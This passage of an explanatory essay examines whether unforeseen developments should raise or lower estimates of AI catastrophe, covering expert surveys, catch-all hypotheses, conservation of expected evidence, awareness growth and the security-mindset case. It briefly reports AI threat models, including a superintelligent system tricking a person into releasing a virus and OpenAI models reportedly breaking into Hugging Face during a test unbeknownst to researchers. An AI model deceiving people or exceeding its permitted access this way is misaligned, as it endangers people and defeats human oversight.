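# Whether Unconceived Possibilities Should Raise or Lower Estimates of AI Catastrophe

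## Unconceived possibilities and estimates of AI catastrophe

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that it will end in catastrophe. Recent surveys of researchers give medians of around 10%, with individual answers ranging from almost zero to almost certain. Everyone who makes such an estimate knows that they haven't thought of every way the coming decades could go. Since about 2021, researchers, economists and bloggers have disagreed over whether this should raise the estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged.

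### Terms

*AI catastrophe* means human extinction, or a comparably permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. This includes a future in which people live comfortably but can never again decide where their civilization goes, but not a disaster that kills a billion people and leaves survivors able to rebuild and stay in charge. A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim. Because no AI catastrophe has happened, a credence in one can't be calculated from past frequencies. It is a judgment, and two careful people can hold very different ones.

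A *threat model* describes how an AI system could cause harm. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a research group, describes one in which a superintelligent system tricks a human into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts in the same article that automated virology would produce such a virus. He points out that the ordering, temperature and environment all have to be right, and that one misplaced piece ruins the whole.

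An *unconceived possibility* is a development that the person making an estimate has not thought of. Forecasters who have considered a possibility and judged it unlikely can assign it a low probability, defend that number with evidence, and revise it if the evidence changes. They can't do this for a possibility they haven't conceived of, or even give it as an example, because naming it would require having thought of it. Other people often can, since one forecaster may have missed what another worries about most. A possibility is therefore unconceived only for a particular person at a particular time. An unforeseen development may make catastrophe more likely than the estimate assumed (a *harmful surprise*) or less likely (a *helpful surprise*).

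### What people now estimate

In December 2024, AI Impacts, a research group that has polled machine learning researchers since 2016, asked them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. That comes close to AI catastrophe as defined here. The group published the answers in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was about 18%. Just over half of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%. Only one in ten invited researchers replied. The group also thinks its sample has too few people from the frontier AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it used to find researchers.

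The figure's meaning changes a little as people repeat it. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superhuman AI, describes the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The researchers had answered a wider question, so someone who expected everybody to survive under permanent AI rule could also have given a high number.

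The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also reports a 10% estimate, but with a different meaning. It is the median probability that a standing panel of AI experts, surveyed in May and June 2026, gave to an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid. If progress is slow, the median is 2%. The survey counts an event as a catastrophe if more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. A plague that killed that many people would count even if humanity recovered, but a permanent loss of control that killed no one would not.

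Individual estimates vary much more. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that he was giving his own view, not Anthropic's, and that he considers the risk from current models low. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but conceded that nobody knows how to estimate it, in an interview reported by International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, compares the odds of extinction to a coin toss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí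 lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* took both estimates from a series of interviews whose makers admit they did not pick a representative group. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The highest and lowest estimates come from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, below 0.01%. That list draws on Wikipedia and similar compilations, so some of its figures may be old.

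Part of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Some are asked about the next decade and others about the period to 2100, and some about extinction and others about loss of control. The choice of whom to ask matters at least as much. Apart from *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the clearest case is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which describes a poll of the audience at a Harvard University event. The organizers adapted their question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which the median researcher answered 5%. The median audience member chose the band from 40% to 60%. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most, though the organizers had also changed the question slightly, and AI had advanced for two years. Small changes of wording probably have less effect. AI Impacts used four versions of the question in 2023,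 and its *FAQ* on the survey reports a median of 10% for one version and 5% for the other three.

People disagree widely about the risk of AI catastrophe even when they answer the same question. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk by 2050, defining catastrophe as extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control. According to Omni's summary, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%, others thought it low and the evidence very weak, and a further group said that people know far too little to estimate it. Differences of definition cannot explain this disagreement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points to assumptions about how AI will develop, how hard alignment is and how institutions will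 respond. Another assumption, usually unstated, is how much of their estimate people set aside for things they have not thought of, and readers cannot work that out from a percentage alone.

### The catch-all

A credence in AI catastrophe can be taken apart to make that assumption visible. Start with a list of hypotheses about how AI development could go, the good along with the bad, worded so that no two of them can be true together. Then add the *catch-all*, the hypothesis "something not on my list", which holds whatever probability the others leave over. Between them the hypotheses now cover every case, and the rules of probability give:

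P(catastrophe) = Σ P(Hᵢ) × P(catastrophe | Hᵢ) + P(catch-all) × P(catastrophe | catch-all)

Each Hᵢ is a listed hypothesis, the Σ adds up the products for all of them, and the vertical bar reads "given".

After mentioning viruses and cyberattacks, Hinton spoke of "countless other ways it could get rid of us" (International Business Times Australia). He was alluding to the catch-all, but mentioned only the harmful possibilities in it. It also includes unforeseen ways for things to go well.

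Take some invented numbers. Someone lists two hypotheses, one with a probability of 60% and a 5% chance of catastrophe, the other with a probability of 20% and a 45% chance. They contribute 3 and 9 percentage points. The listed possibilities therefore hold 80% of the probability and contribute 12 points, an average catastrophe chance of 15%. The remaining 20% belongs to the catch-all, and the total depends on how dangerous the person takes it to be:

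| Chance of catastrophe under the catch-all | Points it contributes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1 | 13% |
| 15% | 3 | 15% |
| 40% | 8 | 20% |

Now suppose the person forgets the catch-all. Their probabilities add up to only 80%, so the natural fix is to divide each one by 0.8 to bring the total to 100%. This raises the 12% probability of catastrophe to 15%, the same total as in the middle row. By rescaling, the person assumes that catastrophe is exactly as likely in the unlisted cases as in the average listed case, even though rescaling can look like a way to avoid taking a position on the unknown. Reporting the original 12% would require an even stronger assumption, that nothing unlisted could lead to catastrophe.

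The same arithmetic works for any numbers. If *m* is the average chance of catastrophe across the listed possibilities, *w* is the probability of the catch-all, and *q* is the chance of catastrophe under it, the total is *m* + *w* × (*q* − *m*). The catch-all raises the estimate if *q* is above *m* and lowers it if *q* is below *m*. The amount of admitted ignorance, *w*, affects only the size of the change. A person who admits to knowing very little therefore has no reason to revise the estimate if *q* equals *m*, and two people who agree on how little they know can revise theirs in opposite directions if they disagree about *q*.

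The catch-all can also change the total only by a limited amount. With *w* at 20%, the total is 32% if catastrophe is certain under the catch-all and 12% if it is impossible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI, puts the probability above 95%. To get from a listed average of 15% to 95% through the catch-all alone, a person would have to give it about 94% of the probability, even if catastrophe were certain under it. Much of the difference between Yudkowsky's and LeCun's estimates therefore probably comes from how they judge possibilities that both have considered.

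The formula also shows why counting scenarios is a mistake. Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. The aliens might want to trade, study us, convert us, settle on Venus or kill everyone. Someone who lists a hundred such outcomes, one of them lethal, could conclude that the danger is 1%, and someone who lists more harmless outcomes could get it below 0.5%. In the formula, each hypothesis has its own probability, so splitting a harmless outcome into ten more specific ones divides its probability among them and leaves the total unchanged.

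### Three answers and the history of the quarrel

Pessimists set *q* above the listed average because they think surprises mostly break safety plans. Yudkowsky compares this to rocketry, where an engineer's misunderstanding rarely makes the rocket fly better. Optimists answer that unforeseen solutions, slowdowns and benign dynamics are at least as likely as unforeseen dangers, so they set *q* at or below the average. The neutral view is that ignorance alone doesn't justify moving *q* in either direction, since a present credence must already equal the average of the credences one expects to hold after learning more.

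MIRI shaped much of the pessimists' current answer. In late 2021 it published a series of long written conversations between Yudkowsky and more hopeful researchers, including Christiano, and the argument continued through 2022. The participants were mostly specialists, arguing about whether a plan for aligning a very capable system would still work when it met problems its designers had failed to foresee.

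In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen brought the question to a wider audience when he argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody can predict where such a radical technology will lead. Alexander, who then put the probability of extinction at 33%, replied in Astral Codex Ten that Cowen had moved straight from "we have no idea" to "it'll be fine", and called this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. Yudkowsky and Christiano each had a detailed view of how AI would develop, but Cowen and Alexander were now asking what people may conclude if they distrust all such views.

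In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, presented the pessimists' case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book claims that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek in September 2026, the pessimists had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. By the article's account, the mood changed in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it.

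Soares still calls extinction the most likely outcome. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Her objection has some force against any particular threat model, but it is strongest against appeals to the catch-all, including hopeful ones, because nobody can test a route that hasn't been described.

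## The neutral view: ignorance alone moves no estimate

The neutral view rests on *conservation of expected evidence*, the rule that a person's present credence must equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Like other rules of probability, it limits what a person can consistently believe, even about possibilities that nobody can test.

### Where the rule comes from

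Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. If H is true, it is true either together with E or without it, so P(H) is the sum of those two cases. The probability of H and E together is the probability of E multiplied by the probability of H given E, and the same goes for the case without E. This gives:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

This is the law of total probability, which also gave the formula for the catch-all. A consistent person's credence in H will be P(H | E) if they see E and P(H | not E) if E doesn't appear. Their credence today, on the left-hand side, therefore equals the average of their possible future credences, each weighted by its likelihood, on the right-hand side.

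Suppose someone puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 15% and is waiting for the result of a safety test. They think there is a 20% chance that the model will fail, which would raise their estimate to 35%. A pass must then lower it to 10%, since 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 10 = 15. If a pass would leave them at 15%, the weighted average of their future estimates is 19%, so their estimate should already be 19%.

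Yudkowsky named the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, where he illustrates it with the witch trials that Friedrich Spee witnessed as a confessor. If an accused woman ran away, her accusers took this as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. If both outcomes would raise their estimate of her guilt, they had no reason to wait for either one before raising it.

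Someone who expects a decade of AI discoveries to raise their estimate from 15% to 25% on average should say 25% now, and someone who expects the discoveries to lower their estimate should lower it now. This rule doesn't determine how dangerous the catch-all is. A pessimist can set *q*, the chance of catastrophe under the catch-all, at 40% and an optimist can set it at 5%. Both are consistent as long as each expects, on average, to keep that value after learning what the catch-all contained. But neither can defend their value by pointing to their ignorance. They need a reason, based on something they know, to think that unforeseen developments tend one way.

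### How much more worried a person can expect to become

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies this to AI in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He points out that someone who puts the probability of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1% should see at most a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 10%. If they thought that chance was 20%, those futures alone would add 2 percentage points to the average of their future estimates, which should equal their current 1%. In general, nobody should think it more than 1/*x* likely that their estimate will one day be *x* times as high.

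These limits are tight for people with extreme views. The philosopher David Thorstad once estimated the risk at one in five million, which allows at most a one in 10,000 chance that evidence will ever move him above 0.2%. According to Carlsmith, Thorstad now thinks even that figure is too high and doubts that anyone is in a position to estimate the risk. LeCun's estimate of below 0.01% leaves him less than a 1% chance of ever reaching 1%. The rule applies equally to the probability of survival, so it also limits pessimists. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9% leaves him at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 90%.

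Carlsmith thinks many people break the rule because a distant technology doesn't feel real to them. His example is GPT-6, which did not exist when he wrote. Suppose a person is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart", and would put doom at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Their credence today should be 42%. But they may go by their lack of alarm today and say 10%. Or they may do the calculation but underestimate how they would react to a scary smart GPT-6, using 20% instead of 50%, and get 18%.

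Someone who makes the second mistake can lose money. Consider a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 to them, so they would agree now to sell it for $30 on the condition that GPT-6 turns out scary smart. If it does, they will value the ticket at $50 once they have seen the model, but will have to sell it for $30.

Carlsmith made a similar mistake himself. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of doom by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI system would exist by then, which implied only about an 8% chance of doom if such systems existed. He realized that he expected to be far more frightened when facing such systems than an 8% chance would justify, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

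People who expect to be more worried later should raise their estimate now only to the extent that the added worry will come from learning something. People who are afraid of flying know that their estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once they board, but they have no reason to raise it beforehand, since they learn nothing about the risk by boarding. Carlsmith accepts this, but says that on AI he mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen much more.

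Some evidence suggests that people overreact when they revise their estimates. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) measures the movement in a person's credence by adding up the squares of all its changes. It proves that for a consistent person, the expected total by the time the answer is known equals the starting credence times one minus that credence. Someone who starts at 10% should therefore expect a total of 0.09, while a single swing from 5% to 50% adds about 0.2. Among over three thousand forecasters answering nearly 300 geopolitical questions, the paper finds on average 20% more movement than their gains in certainty justified.

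Many people who think about AI risk, including Carlsmith, report large swings of this kind from one day to the next. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that the part they hold changes. If she is right, a person who expects to have many days at 50% shouldn't simply adopt 50%, because on those days they will be forgetting the arguments on the other side. Carlsmith also warns against defending an old estimate for the sake of consistency. If it was too low, he says, it is best to admit the mistake and change it.

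### Steady movement in one direction

The rule requires only that the average of a person's future credences match their present one. Lewis makes this point in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, replying to Yudkowsky, who once wrote that a sane person's beliefs should move like a random walk. A reasonable person can sometimes predict whether their estimate will probably go up or down, because a large chance of a small move one way can balance a small chance of a large move the other way.

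His example is the 2022 French presidential election. A forecaster who in January gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning should have expected the next piece of news to favor him. Good news might raise the forecast to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%. The average stays at 60% only if good news is twice as likely as bad, so the forecaster should have expected a rise to be more likely than a fall, and should have expected repeated rises if Macron kept doing well.

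Deadlines have a similar effect. If a conflict could break out on any day before the end of the year, forecasters lower their estimate a little each day without fighting, though they would raise it sharply if fighting began. Someone who gives AI catastrophe by 2050 a 10% chance, and thinks it could come with little warning, should likewise expect to lower that estimate slowly as the years pass without one.

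Carlsmith infers from this that people who think doom unlikely should generally expect the evidence to reassure them, so if they keep getting more worried, something may be wrong with their reasoning. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray on Average* states a theorem that supports the general expectation. If a hypothesis is true, the logarithm of a person's credence in it, averaged over the evidence the hypothesis would produce, is never lower after seeing the evidence than before.

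But there are exceptions, and AI may be one. Grace gave the example of someone in a boat who is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't, they will see a sign confirming that after one mile. If there is, it has a 10% chance of being large enough to kill them. Their credence in dying is therefore 8%. They expect an 80% chance of finding no sign, which would raise their credence to 10%, and a 20% chance of finding one, which would lower it to zero, so the average is still 8%.

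Someone who thinks powerful AI is likely but not certain to arrive, and would probably turn out fine, is in the same position. They should expect to grow more worried as the technology gets closer, and to relax only after it has arrived and done no harm. That can explain a rise from 8% to 10%, but a rise to 50% would take evidence about how dangerous the technology would be.

### Risks that are hard to study

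Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, used the same reasoning to explain why AI ranks so high among the risks people worry about. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, he considers someone who has just heard the case for a new danger and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is a major risk to human survival. If they could study the question until they knew the answer, they should expect a 90% chance of being reassured and a 10% chance of being alarmed. Overpopulation is an example of the more likely, reassuring outcome. Many serious people feared it in the 1960s and 1970s, and 10% might have been a reasonable estimate then, but it turned out not to be a major risk.

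Climate change is much easier to study than misaligned AI. Climate researchers have tested models, precise concepts such as temperature and sea level, and a record of what earlier changes did to people and animals. People studying misaligned AI, Garfinkel writes, have abstract arguments, loose analogies and the behavior of systems unlike the ones people fear. So worry about the climate could fall as evidence came in, while worry about AI has stayed near its starting point.

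Garfinkel accepts that people may worry about AI largely because they understand it so poorly, but he doesn't agree that this makes the worry a mistake. He compares it to two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of being the kind that pays. The first has a model number, and a call to the manufacturer will probably establish that it doesn't pay. If it does, the second machine, which has no markings, becomes the better bet, even though the player still thinks it probably doesn't pay either. Similarly, a person can believe that full knowledge would probably make AI look less dangerous and still be right not to lower their estimate today, because the small chance of a very alarming answer balances the large chance of a reassuring one.

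Readers disagreed about how high the estimate should start. One objected in the comments that many dangers provoke the thought "maybe that could be huge", and that about 99% of them later fade. If those end up at 1% and the rest at certainty, the starting credence should be 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 2%. Garfinkel answered that he meant 10% only for the most plausible candidates, and that he would start below 1% for most others, such as the collapse of honeybee populations. The reader had already conceded that 10% could be reasonable if many people had thought hard about a danger and were still worried, which is true of AI. Another reader argued that the prospect of machines more powerful than people is alarming enough that even starting at 50% might not be unreasonable. Conservation of expected evidence doesn't determine whether to start at 2%, 10% or 50%, since each is consistent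 with its own set of expectations about what further study would show.

### Ignorance as a reason for comfort or alarm

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander accuses Cowen of the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, then looks for a better argument that Cowen might have meant and comes up with three candidates.

One version of the argument is that things very rarely wipe out humanity, so without strong evidence people should stay close to that low base rate. Alexander replies that the base rate depends on what one counts. Of perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none has killed everyone. But he also counts about a dozen occasions on which one human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and says that the successor wiped out its predecessor each time. That second record is more doubtful than he suggests, because nobody knows that the successor caused each extinction. His main point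 still holds, because anyone who relies on a base rate has to justify the choice of cases. This version therefore isn't really an argument from ignorance, and it could legitimately lower an estimate if the cases were well chosen.

The other two candidates have simpler flaws. One is to list a hundred possible futures and give catastrophe a 1% chance, which is the mistake Alexander illustrates with his alien starship. The other is to treat a danger as zero until someone proves it, which confuses a lack of studies with studies that found no danger. Alexander says doctors did this early in the Covid pandemic, when they told people there was no evidence of spread between humans although nobody had looked into it.

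Cowen called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility" and gave no percentage, so it is hard to tell which of these arguments he meant. He also remarked that destruction is easier to describe than survival, but that remark is about how people form their estimates and doesn't depend on any of these arguments.

The opposite mistake is to go from "nobody knows what a superhuman AI would do" to "it will kill everyone". Garfinkel notices a mild form of it in people who ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone. They seem to assume a high probability and ask for evidence to lower it. In 2018 Carlsmith overheard a more explicit version from someone who said roughly that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort. Like Spee's accusers, such a person lets observations raise their credence but never lower it.

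Alexander says that if you know nothing at all about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone who gives a different number has to make a specific case for it. This is an application of the *principle of indifference*, under which each of *n* possibilities gets a probability of 1/*n* if you have no reason to favor any of them over the others. A statement and its denial are two possibilities, so each gets 50%.

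The trouble is that *n* depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Take again the person whose listed hypotheses average a 15% chance of catastrophe and who reserves 20% for the catch-all. Suppose they want to set *q* by indifference:

| How they divide the unlisted cases | *q* | Total estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI never becomes powerful enough to take over; it does and people keep control; it does and they lose everything | 1/3 | about 19% |
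| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 1/2 | 22% |
| Extinction; survival under permanent AI rule; neither | 2/3 | about 25% |

The answer changes from row to row, even though the person knows no more in one than in another. Someone who gave 50% to every statement they couldn't judge, instead of dividing, would do worse. They would give 50% each to extinction, to survival under permanent AI rule and to neither, a total of 150% for three mutually exclusive outcomes.

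Alexander rejects the count of a hundred futures because they aren't equally specific or equally likely, and the same objection applies to a count of two. His 50% is easier to defend for bloxors, because someone who doesn't know what the words mean has no other way to divide the possibilities. Nobody is that ignorant about AI, including Alexander, whose own estimate was 33%. If ignorance moved every estimate toward 50%, admitting more of it would raise LeCun's estimate and lower Yudkowsky's, but neither side usually appeals to the unknown that way.

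### Possibilities that nobody has stated

The derivation of conservation of expected evidence requires that a person can name E, the evidence they may receive. For a possibility they have never thought of, they have no P(E) and no P(H | E), so they have no plan for responding to it. Philosophers call it *awareness growth* when a person first considers such a possibility. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson 2021) is a book-length introduction to the subject, which economists and computer scientists had studied for some time before philosophers did.

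The best-known proposal comes from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, who call it *reverse Bayesianism*. If A and B are two possibilities that a person already knew about and that can't both be true, learning of a third should leave the ratio between them as it was:

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Here P is the person's credence before the discovery and P⁺ their credence after it. Someone who gave two hypotheses 60% and 20% could lower them to 45% and 15% to make room for a new one, but not to 50% and 10%.

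Steele and Stefánsson show that learning of a new possibility can reasonably change the relative probabilities of two old ones. Suppose your partner says she has to work late, and you then see her entering your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Someone then suggests that they could be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now looks less likely relative to friendship, because a surprise party would also explain what you saw.

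The same can happen with AI. A newly discovered possibility may specify part of the catch-all and also change how dangerous the listed hypotheses look, so an estimate can move further after a discovery than the size of the catch-all suggests. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general rule for how credences should change when awareness grows unexpectedly.

They reach a different conclusion about people who expect their awareness to grow, as anyone making a long-range AI forecast should. Such people may be unable to say what they will discover, but they can still consider how those discoveries might change their credence in something they already understand, such as AI catastrophe. Someone whose credence is 15% might see a 60% chance of ending up at 5%, a 30% chance of ending up at 20%, and a 10% chance of ending up at 60%. Weighted by probability, these outcomes contribute 3,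 6 and 6 percentage points, which add up to the current 15%.

Steele and Stefánsson call the requirement that the sum come out this way *Awareness Reflection*. Its derivation again uses the law of total probability, with the person's possible future credences in place of E. It also assumes that the person would defer to their better-informed self, so that if they learned they would one day be at 60%, they would move to 60% now. If someone violates the requirement, a bookmaker can offer them a series of bets that they consider individually fair but that together guarantee them a loss.

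So the rule holds, but under two conditions. First, the person must only gain awareness. Steele and Stefánsson exclude mind-altering drugs and other experiences that would make a future self less trustworthy, and a nervous flyer's panic presumably counts as one of these. Second, the person must have definite expectations about their future credences. If they can't assign probabilities to the credences they might hold after the discoveries, they have no average for the rule to constrain.

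In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can handle awareness growth, and that philosophers have been wrong to regard catch-all hypotheses as defective. On this view, someone who discovers something new is learning to tell apart possibilities they had lumped together. Conservation of expected evidence would then apply directly to the catch-all, since the pieces it splits into must have the same total probability as the whole and, on average, the same chance of catastrophe.

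The most serious challenge to the neutral view concerns the second condition. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that when people who want to do the most good for everyone compare strategies, they can't trust their intuitions to account precisely enough for the many relevant futures they can't conceive of. He also argues that they can't assume the unknown considerations cancel out, because discovering a new reason for pessimism would upset the balance, and they have no grounds for thinking the balance was exact before.

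The first half of this argument is weak on its own. A coin that has landed heads is no longer balanced between heads and tails, but 50% was still the right credence before the toss. The second half is harder to answer. A coin has a known symmetry, but people have reasons to expect both good and bad surprises from AI, and these may not be equally strong. Rescaling sets *q* equal to the listed average, which assumes that the list is a fair sample of everything that could happen.

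DiGiovanni considers every consequence of an action, however distant, not just AI catastrophe. If his argument also applies to AI catastrophe, a person should give *q* as a range. If that range is 5% to 40%, the total in the example runs from 13% to 20%, and ignorance makes the estimate vaguer without moving it up or down. Steele and Stefánsson are more optimistic about narrowing such a range. They suggest that a policymaker considering a plan to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight could judge its unknown effects to be bad on balance, because the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies were mostly disruptive. A pessimist about AI could argue the same way, but would need evidence that surprises do more harm than good.

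## The pessimists' view: surprises mostly break safety plans

The neutral view allows for reasons to think that unforeseen developments tend one way, and pessimists draw such a reason from engineering. In a 2023 podcast interview, Yudkowsky said that he saw no hopeful outcome consistent with his understanding of AI, so a good outcome would require him to be wrong. He was sure that he was wrong about something. But he said that people building a rocket for the first time should also expect to be wrong about something, and that it would be surprising if their mistake made the rocket go "twice as high on half the fuel".

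In 2021 he had said humanity needed a *positive model violation*, or "miracle", by which he meant a development that contradicts part of his background picture and makes survival more likely. One reader explained the term with a lottery. Winning a million dollars with a ticket is a surprise, but winning without a ticket means your model of how lotteries work is wrong.

In 2022 Yudkowsky advised people to be ready for a miracle without assuming a particular one. In the worlds that survive, he wrote, people face how bad their chances are and keep trying to improve them, so that they have the resources to benefit when their model finally proves wrong in a way that helps them. Another reader took him to be warning against the tempting argument that, since everyone is doomed if things are as they appear, one may as well plan around some convenient assumption. A person who needs several such assumptions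 is planning for a very unlikely world.

The reader with the lottery example also pointed out that people understand lotteries very well, but have much weaker models of intelligence, AI development and geopolitics. They should therefore expect those models to fail in both good and bad ways. To claim that bad failures will be far more common, pessimists need an argument beyond the remark about rockets. Much of their case comes from computer security. In the 2023 interview, Yudkowsky said the chance of getting a secure operating system from people who doubt that security is hard is "effectively zero".

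### From ordinary paranoia to the security mindset

Bruce Schneier, who wrote a leading textbook on cryptography, says that engineers think about how to make things work, while people with a *security mindset* think about how to make them fail. *AI safety mindset*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, quotes him and gives the example of SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier linked to its owner. The obvious use is to paint it on your valuables to prove they are yours. Someone with a security mindset notices that you could also paint it on your neighbor's valuables and call the police.

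Yudkowsky thinks that imagining attacks is only half of the skill. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), the first of his two dialogues on the subject, illustrates the other half with passwords. A programmer imagines an attacker reading the file that holds everyone's passwords, and hides the file in a protected part of the system. The programmer could also encrypt the file, but the computer has to decrypt it to check a password, so the key must be somewhere on the machine, and the attacker may steal that as well. Amber, one of the two speakers, replies that the attacker now has to steal two things. Coral, the security expert, calls this *ordinary paranoia*, which means thinking of attacks and blocking each one with a measure you imagine will stop it. Encrypting the file adds little, because someone who can read one protected file can probably read another.

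Coral wants the computer to check passwords without storing them. It can store a *hash* of each password, a string that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to turn back into it. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares the two strings. The designer no longer has to assume that nobody can steal the file. The system still depends on the hash being hard to reverse, but experts can study that separately. MIRI describes this half of security as "defending against mistakes in your own assumptions".

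The deeper habit can also protect people who fail to imagine the attack. Airlines and other companies used to send email from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, because they assumed any replies would go nowhere. Someone then registered the domain and, according to Arbital, received bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A clever employee might have foreseen this, but one who didn't could still have avoided it by refusing, on principle, to use a domain the company didn't control.

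In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company whose drones will fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. The head of the project isn't worried that somebody might trick the drones into giving away money, because nobody will program them to do that. Coral thinks he is picturing the system working as intended. His engineers will find the bugs that ordinary users run into, but they will miss holes that appear only when someone searches for them. They also can't leave security until the end, because an attacker may get in through any exposed component or anything it interacts with. OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, can't do a tenth of what the popular system Ubuntu does. Coral thinks this is because its developers can keep only so many assumptions in mind.

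### Why a surprise is more likely to break a plan

Suppose a safety plan works only if five independent assumptions all hold, and each has a 95% chance of holding. The plan then has a 77% chance of working (0.95⁵). If it also depends on five equally reliable, independent assumptions nobody has noticed, the chance falls to 60% (0.95¹⁰). Every further unnoticed assumption lowers it again. A surprise helps only if it makes one of the assumptions more likely to hold, makes one unnecessary, or opens another route to success.

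Arbital contrasts bridges with ciphers to explain why this matters more in some fields than in others. A bridge engineer has to find one design that stays up, while a cryptographer has to find one that defeats every attack an opponent could think of. Even if every attack so far has failed, the next could succeed, so cryptographers presume a new scheme is insecure until it has survived a long series of attacks. Philip Zimmermann, who invented the encryption program PGP, devised a cipher in college that he thought no government could break, and years later he found it in textbooks as a homework exercise for beginners in codebreaking.

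Additional safeguards can make matters worse. The German Enigma machine scrambled letters by passing them through a series of wheels. Its designers added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels for a second scrambling. But the reflector also meant that the machine could never encode a letter as itself, which codebreakers found extremely useful.

Arbital concedes that an AI system won't be an attacker if everything goes right, but gives other reasons for bringing the security mindset to AI. A powerful system will search hard for whatever scores best on its objective, including options its designers missed. Most earlier proposals for AI safety turned out to be incomplete, and nobody has built a smarter-than-human system before. Pessimists also think a failure could be impossible to undo, which would leave developers no chance to patch the plan.

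### How security claims have fared in cryptography

Cryptography is a good place to test the pessimists' claim, because designers publish what they think their systems can withstand and other people try to prove them wrong. Since 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been evaluating systems meant to resist quantum computers. In *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a post on the cr.yp.to blog, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein states that attackers have broken many new designs of this kind. The post focuses on systems based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

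Some security claims failed gradually. In 2010 a paper proposed a system using lattices of dimension 256 and estimated that breaking it would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations. Later papers each reduced the number of operations needed a little, until the original estimate was far too high. FrodoKEM, a later system based on the same design, uses much larger lattices. Researchers published further improvements to the general attack in October and December 2025. In February 2026 a paper claimed a small additional reduction in the work needed to break ML-KEM, a lattice system that NIST had by then made a standard. The reduction came from a structure in ML-KEM's lattices that the official security analysis had set aside because no known attack used it.

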